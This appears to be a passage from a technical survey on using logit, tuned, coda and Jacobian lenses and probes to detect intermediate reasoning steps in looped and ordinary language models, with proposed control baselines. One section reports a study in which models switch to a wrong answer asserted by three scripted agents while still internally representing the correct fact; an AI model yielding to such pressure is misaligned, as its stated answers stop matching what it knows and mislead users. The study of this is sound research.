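A bridge entity can appear too late for the model to use because an ordinary model has different weights in every layer. If the layers that store the fact about Lennon's wife come before the layer where Lennon appears, the model can't go back to them. The second lookup can therefore happen only if the bridge entity rises early enough.

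In *Optimizing Multi-Hop Document Retrieval Through Intermediate Representations*, Lin, Liu and Liu (2025) looked for the layer whose state would make the best search query for the next document. They reported the same order in several open models, with the probability of the intermediate answer under the logit lens rising at earlier layers than that of the final answer. Their plot compares only these two answers, so other plausible names may also have risen early.

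### Looped models trained on chains of facts

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know every fact it has seen and can invent the entities. Kohli and colleagues built a graph of 2,000 entities linked by 200 relations, with one token for each entity and relation. The model reads a starting entity and two relations and must output the entity at the end of the chain. It has learned each fact separately, and the question does not include the bridge entity in the middle of the chain.

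One study ran a four-layer looped model twice per question and applied the logit lens after every layer. It checked for the bridge entity at the position of the first relation and for the answer at the position of the second. The results depended on how long the model had been trained. Early in training, the model answered the training questions correctly from memory, and the lens did not reliably decode the bridge entity. Later, the bridge entity became decodable, with the answer following at greater depth, and the model began to answer new questions built from facts it had already seen combined. Much later, it could also combine facts it had only seen alone.

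When a model has memorized the answers, the bridge entity does not appear, but once the same model has learned to combine facts, the bridge entity appears before the answer on the same kind of question. This is some of the best evidence that the ordering test detects intermediate computation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar order in an ordinary eight-layer model trained on the same kind of task (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026). By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the position of the first relation. The answer began to rise at the position of the second relation only after layer 5, while the token for that relation faded.

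*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to chains of 6 and 12 relations, using looped models that Kohli and colleagues released. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to identify each entity along the chain. These classifiers are more sensitive than a lens because they are trained on the correct entities, whatever form the model stores them in. The entities became decodable one after another in chain order.

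In one of the two models, which always ran six loops in training, the earlier entities stayed decodable after the later ones appeared, but they faded in a model trained with a varying number of loops. An intermediate result doesn't have to fade when the answer appears, so requiring an X-shaped crossover is too strict as a general criterion.

A model can answer correctly without computing intermediate results. In an earlier version of their task, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of up to 40 relations, and the models seemed to handle chains of 80. But when the researchers swapped hidden states between questions, they found that the answers depended mostly on the last few relations. If a relation maps many entities to the same one, a few relations in a row can lead to the same entity from almost any start. The researchers removed this shortcut by making every relation a permutation,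 so that no two entities map to the same one. Arithmetic has similar shortcuts. A model can answer (7 − 3) \* 0 without working out the 4, and this question would pass the filters that Lu and colleagues used.

The order in which results appear also does not prove that one depends on the other. Massoli and colleagues trained other looped models to recall single facts about invented people, such as a birth city or an employer, a task that involves no bridge entity. They measured how well a trained decoder could predict the facts after each loop. For a four-loop model trained on 20,000 people, the decoder's performance reached 95 percent of its final level after about two loops. With 100,000 people, it took nearly four. When they trained the models to predict the facts after every loop, with a separate readout for each loop, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop in all eight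 configurations tested.

The depth at which a token becomes readable also depends on how much the model has stored and how its developers trained it. A model could look up Italy and the lira in parallel, and Italy might appear first only because it is the easier association. Chains of 6 or 12 entities make this explanation less likely, since all the entities would have to become readable in the right order by coincidence. The explanation remains plausible when there is only one intermediate result and one answer, as in Huginn's sums.

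A model does not necessarily use a bridge entity that a lens can decode. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-loop model that gave the correct bridge entity a probability of 1.000 after the first loop. Yet the model correctly answered only 8.3 percent of the questions that combined facts it had seen only in isolation.

### Tokyo, Italy and 47 + 38

These small models have simple vocabularies and a single task. There is less evidence for released looped language models, and it comes mainly from individual prompts that Wang and Reid decoded with the Jacobian lens. On the sushi prompt, the answer, "Tokyo," appears early, which shows that Huginn can resolve a two-hop question within two or three steps. If Huginn computed the bridge entity, Japan, before the answer, it did so within those same steps.

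The clearest intermediate result comes from Ouro, which Wang and Reid gave the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of loop 1, the lens decoded words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In loop 2 it decoded "Italy", which stayed readable in loops 3 and 4. Italy appears nowhere in the prompt, so Ouro did not copy it. The ordering test also requires knowing when the currency became readable.

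Wang and Reid also gave both looped models a version of this riddle as a chat question, asking which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. For each word, they counted the combinations of layer and text position where it was among the main components of the hidden state. In Ouro, which correctly answered "the Italian lira", the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops, while the count for the wrong answer "euro" fell from 259 in loop 2 to 188. Huginn answered that the currency "was the Euro", and Italy and related words appeared at only 5 combinations across its 67 decoded layers.

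One question is weak evidence that Huginn answered wrongly because it never produced "Italy" as an intermediate result, which is how Wang and Reid interpret the error. The two models also differ in architecture, training data and size. The counts include the models' replies, so part of Ouro's total for "Italy" may come from positions where the model was writing "Italian" or had already written it.

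As Ouro worked on 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared two loops before the full answer. "Eighty" is the first part of 85, or a rough estimate of it, and Wang and Reid describe it as a partial answer. It is not a value the model would use in a further step, as 15 and 70 would be in column addition. Its early appearance therefore fits gradual refinement at least as well as a calculation in steps.

### Steps that the test can miss

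The order of two events is visible only if the readings are frequent enough to separate them. Lu and colleagues read one block per recurrent step, but each step of Huginn has four blocks, and a multiplication and an addition might both fit into one step. The following ranks are invented:

| Block | Rank of 6 | Rank of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, R1 | 30 | 45 |
| Step 1, R2 | 1 | 20 |
| Step 1, R3 | 2 | 1 |
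| Step 2, R3 | 2 | 1 |

This model computes 6 before 7. Readings from R3 alone show both digits near the top from step 1 onwards, with the answer slightly ahead, which is close to what Lu and colleagues describe. Their separate plots for the other blocks also showed no sign of intermediate steps, which counts somewhat against the choice of block as the explanation. But averaging over 67 questions could easily hide a lead that lasts for only one reading.

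Massoli and colleagues show that a looped model can perform several steps in one loop. One of their models, with only four layers in the loop, reached 80 percent accuracy on chains of six relations by the end of loop 2, an average of three relations per loop. When they replaced one entity in the hidden state with another and ran one more loop, the next two entities in the chain changed to match in 81 to 98 percent of cases. Reading such a model's hidden state only once per loop would make several entities seem to appear at the same time.

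The intermediate result may also sit at an earlier token position, as Curth and colleagues' work with family stories suggested. In 2\*3+1, the model can compute the 6 at the 3, before it has read "+1". In all four studies of synthetic chains, the researchers found the bridge entity at the position of the relation that produces it. Lu and colleagues examined only the last position of the prompt, where a 6 computed at the 3 may never appear.

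This doesn't have to happen. Ni and Zou found that in several ordinary models, bridge entities are sometimes readable at the last position of a prompt as well. Decoding every position is the remedy, but a prompt with four solved examples has dozens of positions, and each one is another chance for a 6 to rank highly by accident. A matched control would need the same number of chances.

The researcher also has to decide in advance which intermediate result to look for. The prompt that Lu and colleagues used for the 67 questions contains the solved example (6 − 4) + 5 = 7. Working from left to right gives 2, but a model could add 5 to 6 first and get 11, or take 4 from 5 and get 1. All four of their solved examples allow this kind of regrouping because they contain only additions and subtractions. Products are less flexible, but (9 + 8) \* 2 can still become 18 + 16. If Huginn regroups, tracking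 the left-to-right value will find nothing even though the model works in steps. One could test every possible grouping, but two or three candidates per question would cover much of the range of ten digits, and some would rank highly by chance. Two-hop questions have less of this problem because they usually have one natural bridge entity.

Many intermediate results span more than one token. Lu and colleagues excluded questions with such results, such as (9 + 8) \* 2, whose intermediate result is 17. If the vocabulary splits 17 into 1 and 7, a high rank for 1 could reflect 17, any other number from 10 to 19, or the digit itself. Wang and Reid count the restriction to single tokens among the main limits of the Jacobian lens. Different tokens can also represent the same value. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model they used for comparison, the word "Italy" appeared among the main components of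 the state at 344 places, and the Chinese word for Italy at a further 102. A researcher who tracked only the English word would have missed those 102. For arithmetic, "six" may be worth tracking alongside 6.

For longer names, Ni and Zou take the first token of each substantial word and keep the best rank among those tokens. They drop tokens that the bridge entity shares with the answer or with another entity in the comparison. This lets them test more questions, but not all. In a category about the cities where people's universities are located, 23 percent of the bridge entities share all their substantial words with the answer and are excluded.

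### A stronger baseline than "the"

The word "the" is a weak baseline for the two digits, because a prompt full of sums makes every digit rank above it. In Lu and colleagues' lists of decoded tokens for step 8, three to five of the top five tokens after R3 are digits under the logit lens. An intermediate result may therefore rank above "the" only because it is a digit.

If the ten digits filled the top ten places in random order, each digit would have an average rank of 5.5 and would enter the top three on 30 percent of questions. These ranks would look excellent in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The correct digit, 6, would have to rank better than this chance level to count as evidence that Huginn had computed it.

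Ni and Zou's study has a much better control. They gave ordinary models two-hop statements, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The bridge entity, Spain, appears nowhere in the text. Each model first answered on its own. Three scripted agents then all asserted the same wrong answer, taken from a fact with a different bridge entity, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou tested whether models that switched to the agents' answer still represented Spain.

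For each question, they picked a control entity, which was the bridge entity of another fact in the same category. For the question about Spain, this would be another country that nobody mentions. They then compared how often each one ranked among the top $k$ tokens at the point where the model begins its answer:

$$\text{excess}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{rank}(b_q)\le k]-\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{rank}(c_q)\le k]\Big)$$

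Here $b_q$ is the bridge entity for question $q$, $c_q$ is the control, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ni and Zou averaged the result over a set of layers they had chosen before the test using other questions. An excess of 0 means the correct country does no better than a wrong one.

Ni and Zou mostly used a threshold of k = 100, which a random token would meet less than 0.1 percent of the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the control entities met it 2 to 5 percent of the time on the development questions. The model evidently ranks country and city names highly in general on these prompts. If we had used a baseline such as "the", we would have wrongly attributed all of this effect to the bridge entity.

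The following values are for the Jacobian lens:

| Model | Answering alone, k = 100 (development questions) | After giving in, k = 10 | After giving in, k = 100 | After giving in, k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

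The answers that the models gave under pressure strengthen the result. The models that gave in were stating a different answer, yet in three of the four the original bridge entity still clearly beat the control. It can't have done so just because it was associated with the word the model was about to produce, as Spain could when a model is about to say "Madrid".

The size of the effect depends heavily on the threshold k. With k = 10, only Qwen3.5-4B shows any excess. Its excess falls from 0.85 to 0.70 as k goes from 100 to 500. Raising k cannot remove hits, so the control must have gained more of them than the bridge entity did. Ni and Zou also compared the ranks without a threshold and found the bridge entity ahead of the control in all four models, by factors of about 3 to 25.

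A low value is harder to interpret than a high one. On the development questions, Ni and Zou had a coordinator tell the models which answer to give, regardless of their own answers. The excess for the original bridge entity dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three. A model that has been given the answer may not need to look up the bridge entity. Similarly, Huginn might not need to compute intermediate results for some of its sums if it can get the answer from memory or from the solved examples.

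Ni and Zou tested whether the bridge entity was present, but did not compare its timing with the answer's. Their control could be used in the ordering test by computing the excess at each depth, separately for the intermediate result and the answer. For Huginn, the control for each of the 67 questions could be another question's intermediate result, provided that digit appears in neither the question being tested nor its answer. The threshold would have to be much smaller than 100, because once all ten digits are in the top 100, the intermediate result and the control both count as hits on every question, and the excess is 0 whatever the model has computed. With k = 1 or 2, or with a direct comparison of the two ranks, a 6 that reflects a real multiplication could still stand out from the other digits.

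## What share of the decoded tokens are valid intermediate forms

The token-type share is the fraction of top-ranked tokens that have the form of an intermediate result, whatever their value. Tracking the rank of a specific token, such as 6, requires knowing beforehand that 6 is the value to look for. The token-type share doesn't require this, so it still works when a model regroups a sum in an unexpected way. However, numerals can fill the top ranks for several reasons unrelated to calculation.

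### How to compute the share

Choose a class of tokens $T$, such as the numerals. For each question $q$, decode the state after block $j$ and keep the set $D_{q,j}$ of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. The share at block $j$ is the average fraction of these tokens that belong to the class:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\frac{|D_{q,j}\cap T|}{k}$$

If the top five tokens are 5, 3, 1, "answer" and "None" for one question and 3, 2, 8, 5 and 1 for another, the fractions are 3/5 and 5/5, and the share is 80 percent.

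The share depends on $k$, the number of top tokens counted. If the valid tokens are the ten digits and a minus sign, the share cannot exceed 22 percent at $k = 50$. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, an ordinary model with 44 layers, on additions such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". Between 10 and 40 percent of the top ten tokens were numerals after the feed-forward parts of layers 9 to 17, and again after those of layers 30 to 43. The top token was a numeral only at the last layer, so numerals seem to first appear at layer 9 with $k = 10$ but not until layer 44 with $k = 1$.

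The share depends just as much on which class of tokens counts as valid. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a written-out addition containing the step "8+1 (carry) = 9". Just before the carried 1, the Jacobian lens ranked five variants of the word "carry" at the top and the digit 1 in 82nd place. If only numerals counted, the share there would be zero, although the top tokens name the operation in progress. Just before the 9, the digit 9 ranked first, followed by variants such as "nine", "ninth" and "09", which a researcher could reasonably count or leave out.

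A smaller complication is that vocabularies often have separate tokens for "answer", "Answer" and "answer" with a space in front, and all three appear in the lists that Lu and colleagues print for Huginn. Their class is the set of valid signed-integer prefixes, meaning tokens that can begin a positive or negative whole number. They define it only by the examples 5, 2 and the minus sign, so it is unclear whether a bare space, which also appears in their lists, would count.

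### Numerals in Huginn's top five

Lu and colleagues measured the share with k = 5 on the same 100 questions they used for the rank of the predicted token. They reasoned that because the questions are purely arithmetic, a latent chain of thought should produce numerals on the way to the answer.

Under the logit lens, a large share of the top five tokens after R1, R2 and R3 were signed-integer prefixes, and almost none after R4 were. Under the coda lens, nearly 100 percent were after R4 and virtually none after R1 and R2. One of their printed examples, from step 16, shows the contrast:

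| Block | Top five, logit lens | Numerals | Top five, coda lens | Numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | 3 | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa | 0 |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | 3 | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru | 0 |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 4 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 | 4 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 0 | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 | 5 |

Both lenses decode the same hidden state in each row, so the R4 state scores 0 or 100 percent depending on the lens. This may be because R4 has to supply both the next recurrent step and the coda. The two lenses agree at R3.

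After step 1, the logit lens decodes R1, R2 and R3 as tabs, hash signs and other formatting marks rather than numerals. Under the coda lens, the share for R4 is 20 percent in the printed examples, because the minus sign is the only listed token in the class. By step 8, digits dominate the R4 lists under the coda lens and fill most of the lists for R1 to R3 under the logit lens. The change could mean that Huginn has started to calculate, or only that it predicts that a number should come next.

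Lu and colleagues print 18 logit-lens lists, covering three examples for R1, R2 and R3 at steps 8 and 16. The digit 3 appears in all 18 lists and the digit 5 in 17. Each sum has one natural intermediate result and one answer, so it is unlikely that 3 and 5 belong in the working of all three. Three examples are too few to be conclusive, but at least some of these numerals probably come from something other than the sum being computed.

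### Form without value

A decoder that ignores the hidden state and lists five of the ten digits at random would have a numeral share of 100 percent. Any given digit appears in half of such lists, so the decoder would list the correct intermediate result half the time. If the intermediate result and the answer are different digits, the list would contain at least one of them 78 percent of the time. A reader checking these lists by hand would often find relevant numbers, even though the decoder had computed nothing.

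Numerals should therefore count as evidence of calculation only if they are correct. Baeumel and colleagues checked this in GPT-NeoX-20B by measuring how far the decoded numbers were from the correct sum. No sum exceeded 520, and the vocabulary has a single token for each number in that range, so they could compare a decoded token directly with the whole answer. In the tokens decoded after the feed-forward parts, numerals appeared from layer 9 onwards but were generally far from the correct sum until about layer 35. In layers 9 to 17 and 30 to 34, the share of decoded tokens that were numerals was well above zero, but most of their values were wrong.

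They also tested GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, which got 8 percent of the additions with numbers below 100 right and none of the larger ones. Numerals still appeared among its decoded tokens from the first layer, before the model could have worked out what the question was. The equals sign at the end of the prompt may be enough to produce them, since a number usually follows one. The share would look better at early layers for GPT-2 XL than for GPT-NeoX-20B, which answered 97 percent of the small additions correctly.

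Huginn's high numeral share, too, comes mostly from questions that it went on to get wrong.

### Numerals from the prompt

The four solved examples in Huginn's prompt all end in a number, and any model that can follow a pattern would raise the ranks of numerals after them. The multiple-choice and sentiment experiments by Gupta and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. The transition layer in these experiments is the first layer at which the top tokens are exactly the valid options, which are A, B, C and D for multiple choice and "positive" and "negative" for sentiment. At this layer, a type share reaches 100 percent if $k$ equals the number of options.

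In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the transition layer matched the depth at which copying a state from one task to the other started to carry over the wrong kind of answer. In these models, the share therefore tracked which kind of answer the task requires. But "positive" and "negative" are the possible answers, not intermediate steps, and they fill the top ranks before the model has chosen between them. Digits may well appear in Huginn's lists for the same reason.

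The match failed in Llama3-8B, partly because of how Gupta and colleagues defined the class. On the sentiment task, "neutral" was among the top tokens though it was not an option, and on the exam questions one of the letters was sometimes in lower case. Accepting these variants would have put the transition earlier.

Decoded numerals can also be copies from the prompt. The four solved examples in Huginn's prompt together contain all ten digits, and the question adds three more numbers, so any digit a lens decodes already appears in the text.

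Baeumel and colleagues found GPT-NeoX-20B copying in this way. They decoded the state after the attention part and after the feed-forward part of each layer. After the attention parts of layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, numerals held 87 to 99 percent of the probability on average. Many of these numerals were the numbers to be added. The first number was the top token after at least one attention part on 49 percent of the questions, and the second on 45 percent. Neither number appeared among the top tokens after any feed-forward part.

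Copying of this kind may be part of the calculation, because a model has to bring the numbers together before it can add them. When Baeumel and colleagues replaced attention outputs with those from a question that differed in one number or in the operator, the probability of the correct answer dropped, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Still, an operand at the last position is an input to the calculation. In 2\*3+1, a decoded 3 counts towards the share as much as a decoded 6, but only the 6 would show that the model has multiplied.

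### Words about to be written

A hidden state just before a word must contain whatever the remaining layers need to produce that word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested how far this information can be mistaken for knowledge of the final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, was a set of synthetic puzzles, each with several candidate answers. The model wrote out its reasoning, naming candidates along the way, and finished with an answer line.

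The test included only puzzles that the model solved. It examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in texts where it had not yet named the right one, so the next candidate and the final answer always differed. Two small classifiers were then trained on the same hidden states, one to identify the next candidate and the other to identify the model's final answer.

| Model | Puzzles | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
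|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

At layer 32, the last layer in Qwen3.5-4B, the classifier almost always identified the next candidate but hardly ever the final answer. At layer 20, its accuracy on the next candidate was already 0.906. A classifier too weak to detect the answer would also produce this pattern, so Han and colleagues added an artificial trace of the correct answer to the states. At a tenth of its full strength, the trace raised accuracy on the final answer to 0.317 in Qwen3.5-4B. The classifier could therefore detect a fairly weak signal, at least of the kind they added.

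They also tracked the final answer around the point where the model first wrote it in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the classifier's accuracy was at chance (0.182). It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after. Anyone who tested only the last position before the answer would have concluded that the model's answer was clear from its hidden state.

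Lu and colleagues decode Huginn's state at the last position of the prompt, where the next word is the answer and the answer is a number. We would expect a high share of numerals there from a model about to write any number. The coda lens after R4 makes this especially likely, because the coda was trained to predict the next token from that state.

The effect isn't universal. Han and colleagues found the opposite order on MMLU exam questions when Qwen3-8B wrote out its thinking first. A classifier beat a simple guess by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23 points when predicting the next option mentioned. The model, task, positions and classifier type were all different, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some classifiers did not train properly. But when a question has no written reasoning, as with Huginn's sums, the two targets are the same token,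 so no classifier at that position could tell them apart.

### Sorting tokens by language

Researchers have also used token classes other than numerals, and the longest debate is about language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models four translated words followed by a fifth to translate, such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, the logit lens showed almost no probability for either the Chinese word 花 or the English "flower". Around the middle, the probability of the English words rose sharply, and the Chinese words overtook them only in the last few layers.

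This design is close to the reverse of the numeral count. Wendler and colleagues held the value fixed and watched the form change, since "flower" and 花 both name the right object. They also defined the token class more carefully. Because a token such as "an" exists in English, French and German, they chose words that clearly belong to one language. For Chinese, they used only words that are a single token in both Chinese and English.

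Wendler and colleagues were cautious about concluding that Llama-2 translates into English first and then into Chinese, because the lens could not detect most of each hidden state. Up to layer 70 of 80 in the largest model, the hidden states pointed in directions that affect the token scores about 20 percent as strongly as a typical token's own vector does. They suggest that the middle layers hold concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because English made up about 90 percent of the training text. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) also argues for concepts that do not depend on language, based on experiments that copy hidden states between translation prompts.

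A low share of numerals among the decoded tokens is also hard to interpret because the model may represent numbers in directions that the lens cannot read. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that, in a 36-layer model, trained classifiers identified the digits of sums with over 80 percent accuracy from about layer 24, while the logit lens recovered little before layer 30. Between those layers, the lens would have missed most of the digits even though they were present.

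The choice of lens affects the language results too. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a method that decodes no tokens but compares each state with clusters of states from texts in each language. The logit lens showed the most English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the languages of the task. The tuned lens may overstate the task languages, since its training pulls every state towards the final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason. The amount of English also varied between models and was lower in those with stronger multilingual abilities.

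Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated form from content without using a lens. They took a sentence that Gemma-3-4B translated badly in one direction and well in another, and copied the state at the last position of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. When the successful translation was into English, copying at layer 16 usually switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, and both raised the score for overlap with the English reference translation by 28.5 points. At layer 17, the state from the same sentence raised the score by 36.1 points, compared with 31.8 for the state from the unrelated sentence.

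They saw a similar step on multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another. Copying the state for the same question at layer 17 raised accuracy to 71 percent, while copying a state from a different question left it at about chance. So in this model, a state can specify the kind of output one layer before it specifies the content. If Huginn does something similar with sums, its states could produce lists full of digits before it has computed any particular digit.

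### Sorting tokens by frequency

Gupta and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency in English Wikipedia. One class contained the ten most frequent tokens, mostly punctuation and short function words, and another contained everything outside the top 1,000. Under the tuned lens, more than 75 percent of Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent, compared with about a third of its final predictions. They interpret this as a statistical guess made before the model has processed the context.

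Under the logit lens, by contrast, rare tokens dominate the early layers, and the ten most frequent tokens are a small minority. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing at early layers. The class of rare tokens has tens of thousands of members, so if the lens produces more or less arbitrary tokens, most of them will be rare. A class of eleven numerals would have a tiny share for the same reason.

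They then checked whether the tuned lens was itself producing the common words by comparing each token's average probability at early layers with its average at the last layer. The tuned lens matched the final averages closely, whereas the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the tuned lens adds a learned vector that is the same for every input. It could therefore match the averages by predicting common words regardless of the hidden state.

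Gupta and colleagues' second check is more convincing. They retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, which gave it about as much influence as a far less common word. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. Their argument that a bias in the lens would show up at every layer doesn't hold, because a lens has to fall back on general word frequencies only where the state holds little information about the next word, mainly in the early layers. Feeding the lens an average state, or one from an unrelated text, would be a more direct test. If the common words still ranked first, their ranking would not depend on the text the model was reading.

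The same problem could affect numerals. A tuned lens trained only on prompts that end in a number would learn to predict numerals by default, so numerals would make up a large share of its decoded tokens at every layer.

### Controls for the numeral share

Lu and colleagues had no control questions, so there is no way to tell how many numerals Huginn would have produced without having to calculate. A set of questions like these could supply a baseline:

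| Question | Digits in the question | Calculation needed | Numeric answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 2\*3+1? | yes | yes | yes |
| What is the last number in 2, 3, 1? | yes | no | yes |
| How many legs does a spider have? | no | no | yes |
| Is 2\*3+1 more than 5? | yes | yes | no |
| Are 2, 3, 1 and 5 colours? | yes | no | no |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare. They contain the same digits, and the model is about to write "yes" or "no" in both. If both follow the same solved examples and the comparison question still produces more numerals, neither the answer format nor the next word can explain the difference. Copying could still explain it, since a model that has to calculate will probably bring more of the operands to the last position. The solved examples could also vary between questions, and if 6 ranks highly only when one of the examples contains a 6, it was probably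 copied from there.

To rule out copying more fully, the test has to include the values of the decoded digits. Comparing how often the correct intermediate result $v_q$ is in the top five with the 50 percent expected of random digits isn't enough, because some digits seem to come up more often than others in Huginn. Suppose the lens returns 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 for every question, and 60 out of 100 questions happen to have one of these as their intermediate result. The lists would contain the right value 60 percent of the time. Random digits would do at least this well less than 3 percent of the time, so the result would look like evidence of calculation.

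A better baseline is how often the same lists contain the intermediate results of other questions:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\mathbf{1}[v_q\in D_q]-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{q}\sum_{q'\neq q}\mathbf{1}[v_{q'}\in D_q]$$

In the example, both terms are 60 percent and the excess is zero. This comparison applies the matched control of Ni and Zou to a whole list, and it removes any preference for particular digits that is the same for every question. It would have to exclude questions whose intermediate result also appears in the question or equals the answer.

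The excess does require the researcher to know $v_q$, which the token-type share was meant to avoid. If the researcher allowed for two possible groupings of each sum, either of two values would count, and five random digits include at least one of two given digits 78 percent of the time. The higher baseline would make real calculation harder to detect. A smaller $k$ would help, since two random digits include at least one of the two values only 38 percent of the time.

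## How the choice of decoder changes the result

Control questions and matched digits help only if the lens can decode the hidden state. For Huginn's R4 state, the logit lens returns words like "friendships", while the coda lens returns digits. Since the state is the same, the difference must come from the decoders.

### Why R4 decodes as gibberish

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is different because its output goes back to R1 for the next recurrent step and, after the last step, to the coda. R1, R2 and R3 each feed only the next block. A state that has to suit both R1 and the coda may well be one that the plain unembedding cannot decode.

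This could explain why R4 stands out, but not why the other three blocks decode as digits, since Geiping and colleagues did not train the unembedding to read those either. One possible reason is that Huginn uses a single matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the last hidden state into scores, as Wang and Reid mention in their notes on loading the model. The logit lens therefore ranks a token highly whenever the state resembles that token's input vector. R1 receives the question again at every step, so some of the digits decoded after R1 may come from the question itself, with the resemblance fading by R4. This is a conjecture, but Belrose and colleagues saw something similar in two ordinary models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

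The blocks may also store the same information in different coordinates. Take again the vocabulary of five tokens in which the state (2, 1) puts 7 in first place, and suppose that another block stores the same two numbers in reverse order:

| Token | Row of the unembedding | Score for (2, 1) | Score for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | (0, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
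| answer | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 |

The logit lens now ranks 6 first. The state has lost no information, because swapping the two numbers back restores the 7. But if the problem was 2\*3+1, that 6 looks like the intermediate result of 2\*3.

Belrose and colleagues measured shifts of this kind in Pythia-12B. They compared layers by the covariance of their hidden states, which describes how the numbers in the vector vary together. The covariance differed more between layers that were further apart, and it often changed sharply at the final layer. From layer 4 onwards, two of the numbers had a far larger variance than the rest.

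Outliers like these could produce gibberish on their own. The lens normalizes the whole vector, so a few very large values shrink all the others, and the same few tokens rank highest whatever the question. There is a faint hint of this in Huginn, where the lists that Lu and colleagues print for one sum at step 16 include "unity" among the logit lens's top five tokens after R2, R3 and R4.

Two tests should distinguish these causes. If R4 carries a constant offset, subtracting the average R4 state over many prompts should make the digits reappear under the logit lens. If its coordinates have changed, a learned linear map should recover the digits. If neither works and the coda lens still returns digits, the coda is probably doing more than translating.

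The drop after every fourth block, whatever its cause, may be limited to short arithmetic prompts. Wang and Reid report no such drop on their eight chat prompts, where the logit lens's top token matched the next token at 15 to 25 percent of positions throughout Huginn's loop.

### Biases of the logit lens and the coda lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues measured how strongly the logit lens favours some tokens over others. They averaged the model's output probabilities over a large body of text, which gives each token $v$ an overall probability $p(v)$. They did the same for the lens at layer $\ell$ to get $q_\ell(v)$, and computed

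$$\text{bias}_\ell = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A bias of 4 bits means the probabilities it gives to the tokens the model predicts are, on a geometric average, 16 times too low. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. GPT-Neo is an unfavourable case for the logit lens, which works reasonably well on GPT-2.

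If the lens is biased against digits, 6 will rank low at every layer whether or not the model has multiplied. Comparing 6's rank with another digit's removes the part of the bias that all digits share.

When the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the decoder, which helped only partly. The coda lens uses the same idea with two layers instead of one. But a decoder that contains layers of the model can also do some of the model's computation. If the decoder were all the remaining layers, the final predicted token would have rank 1 at every depth, and we would learn nothing about when the model computed it.

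Suppose that after some step, Huginn's R4 state contains a 6 and the instruction to add 1. The coda's two layers might do the addition, in which case the coda lens would return 7 before the loop had computed it and would never show the 6. It is unclear how much the coda computes. On the chat prompts, the average probability of the next token jumped to 0.47 in the coda, about ten times its highest level in most of the loop, but translation alone could account for a rise that large.

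The coda never received input from R1 or R2 in training, so the lists of "answer" and "answers" that the coda lens returns for R1 may show only how the coda handles unfamiliar input.

### The tuned lens can skip intermediate results

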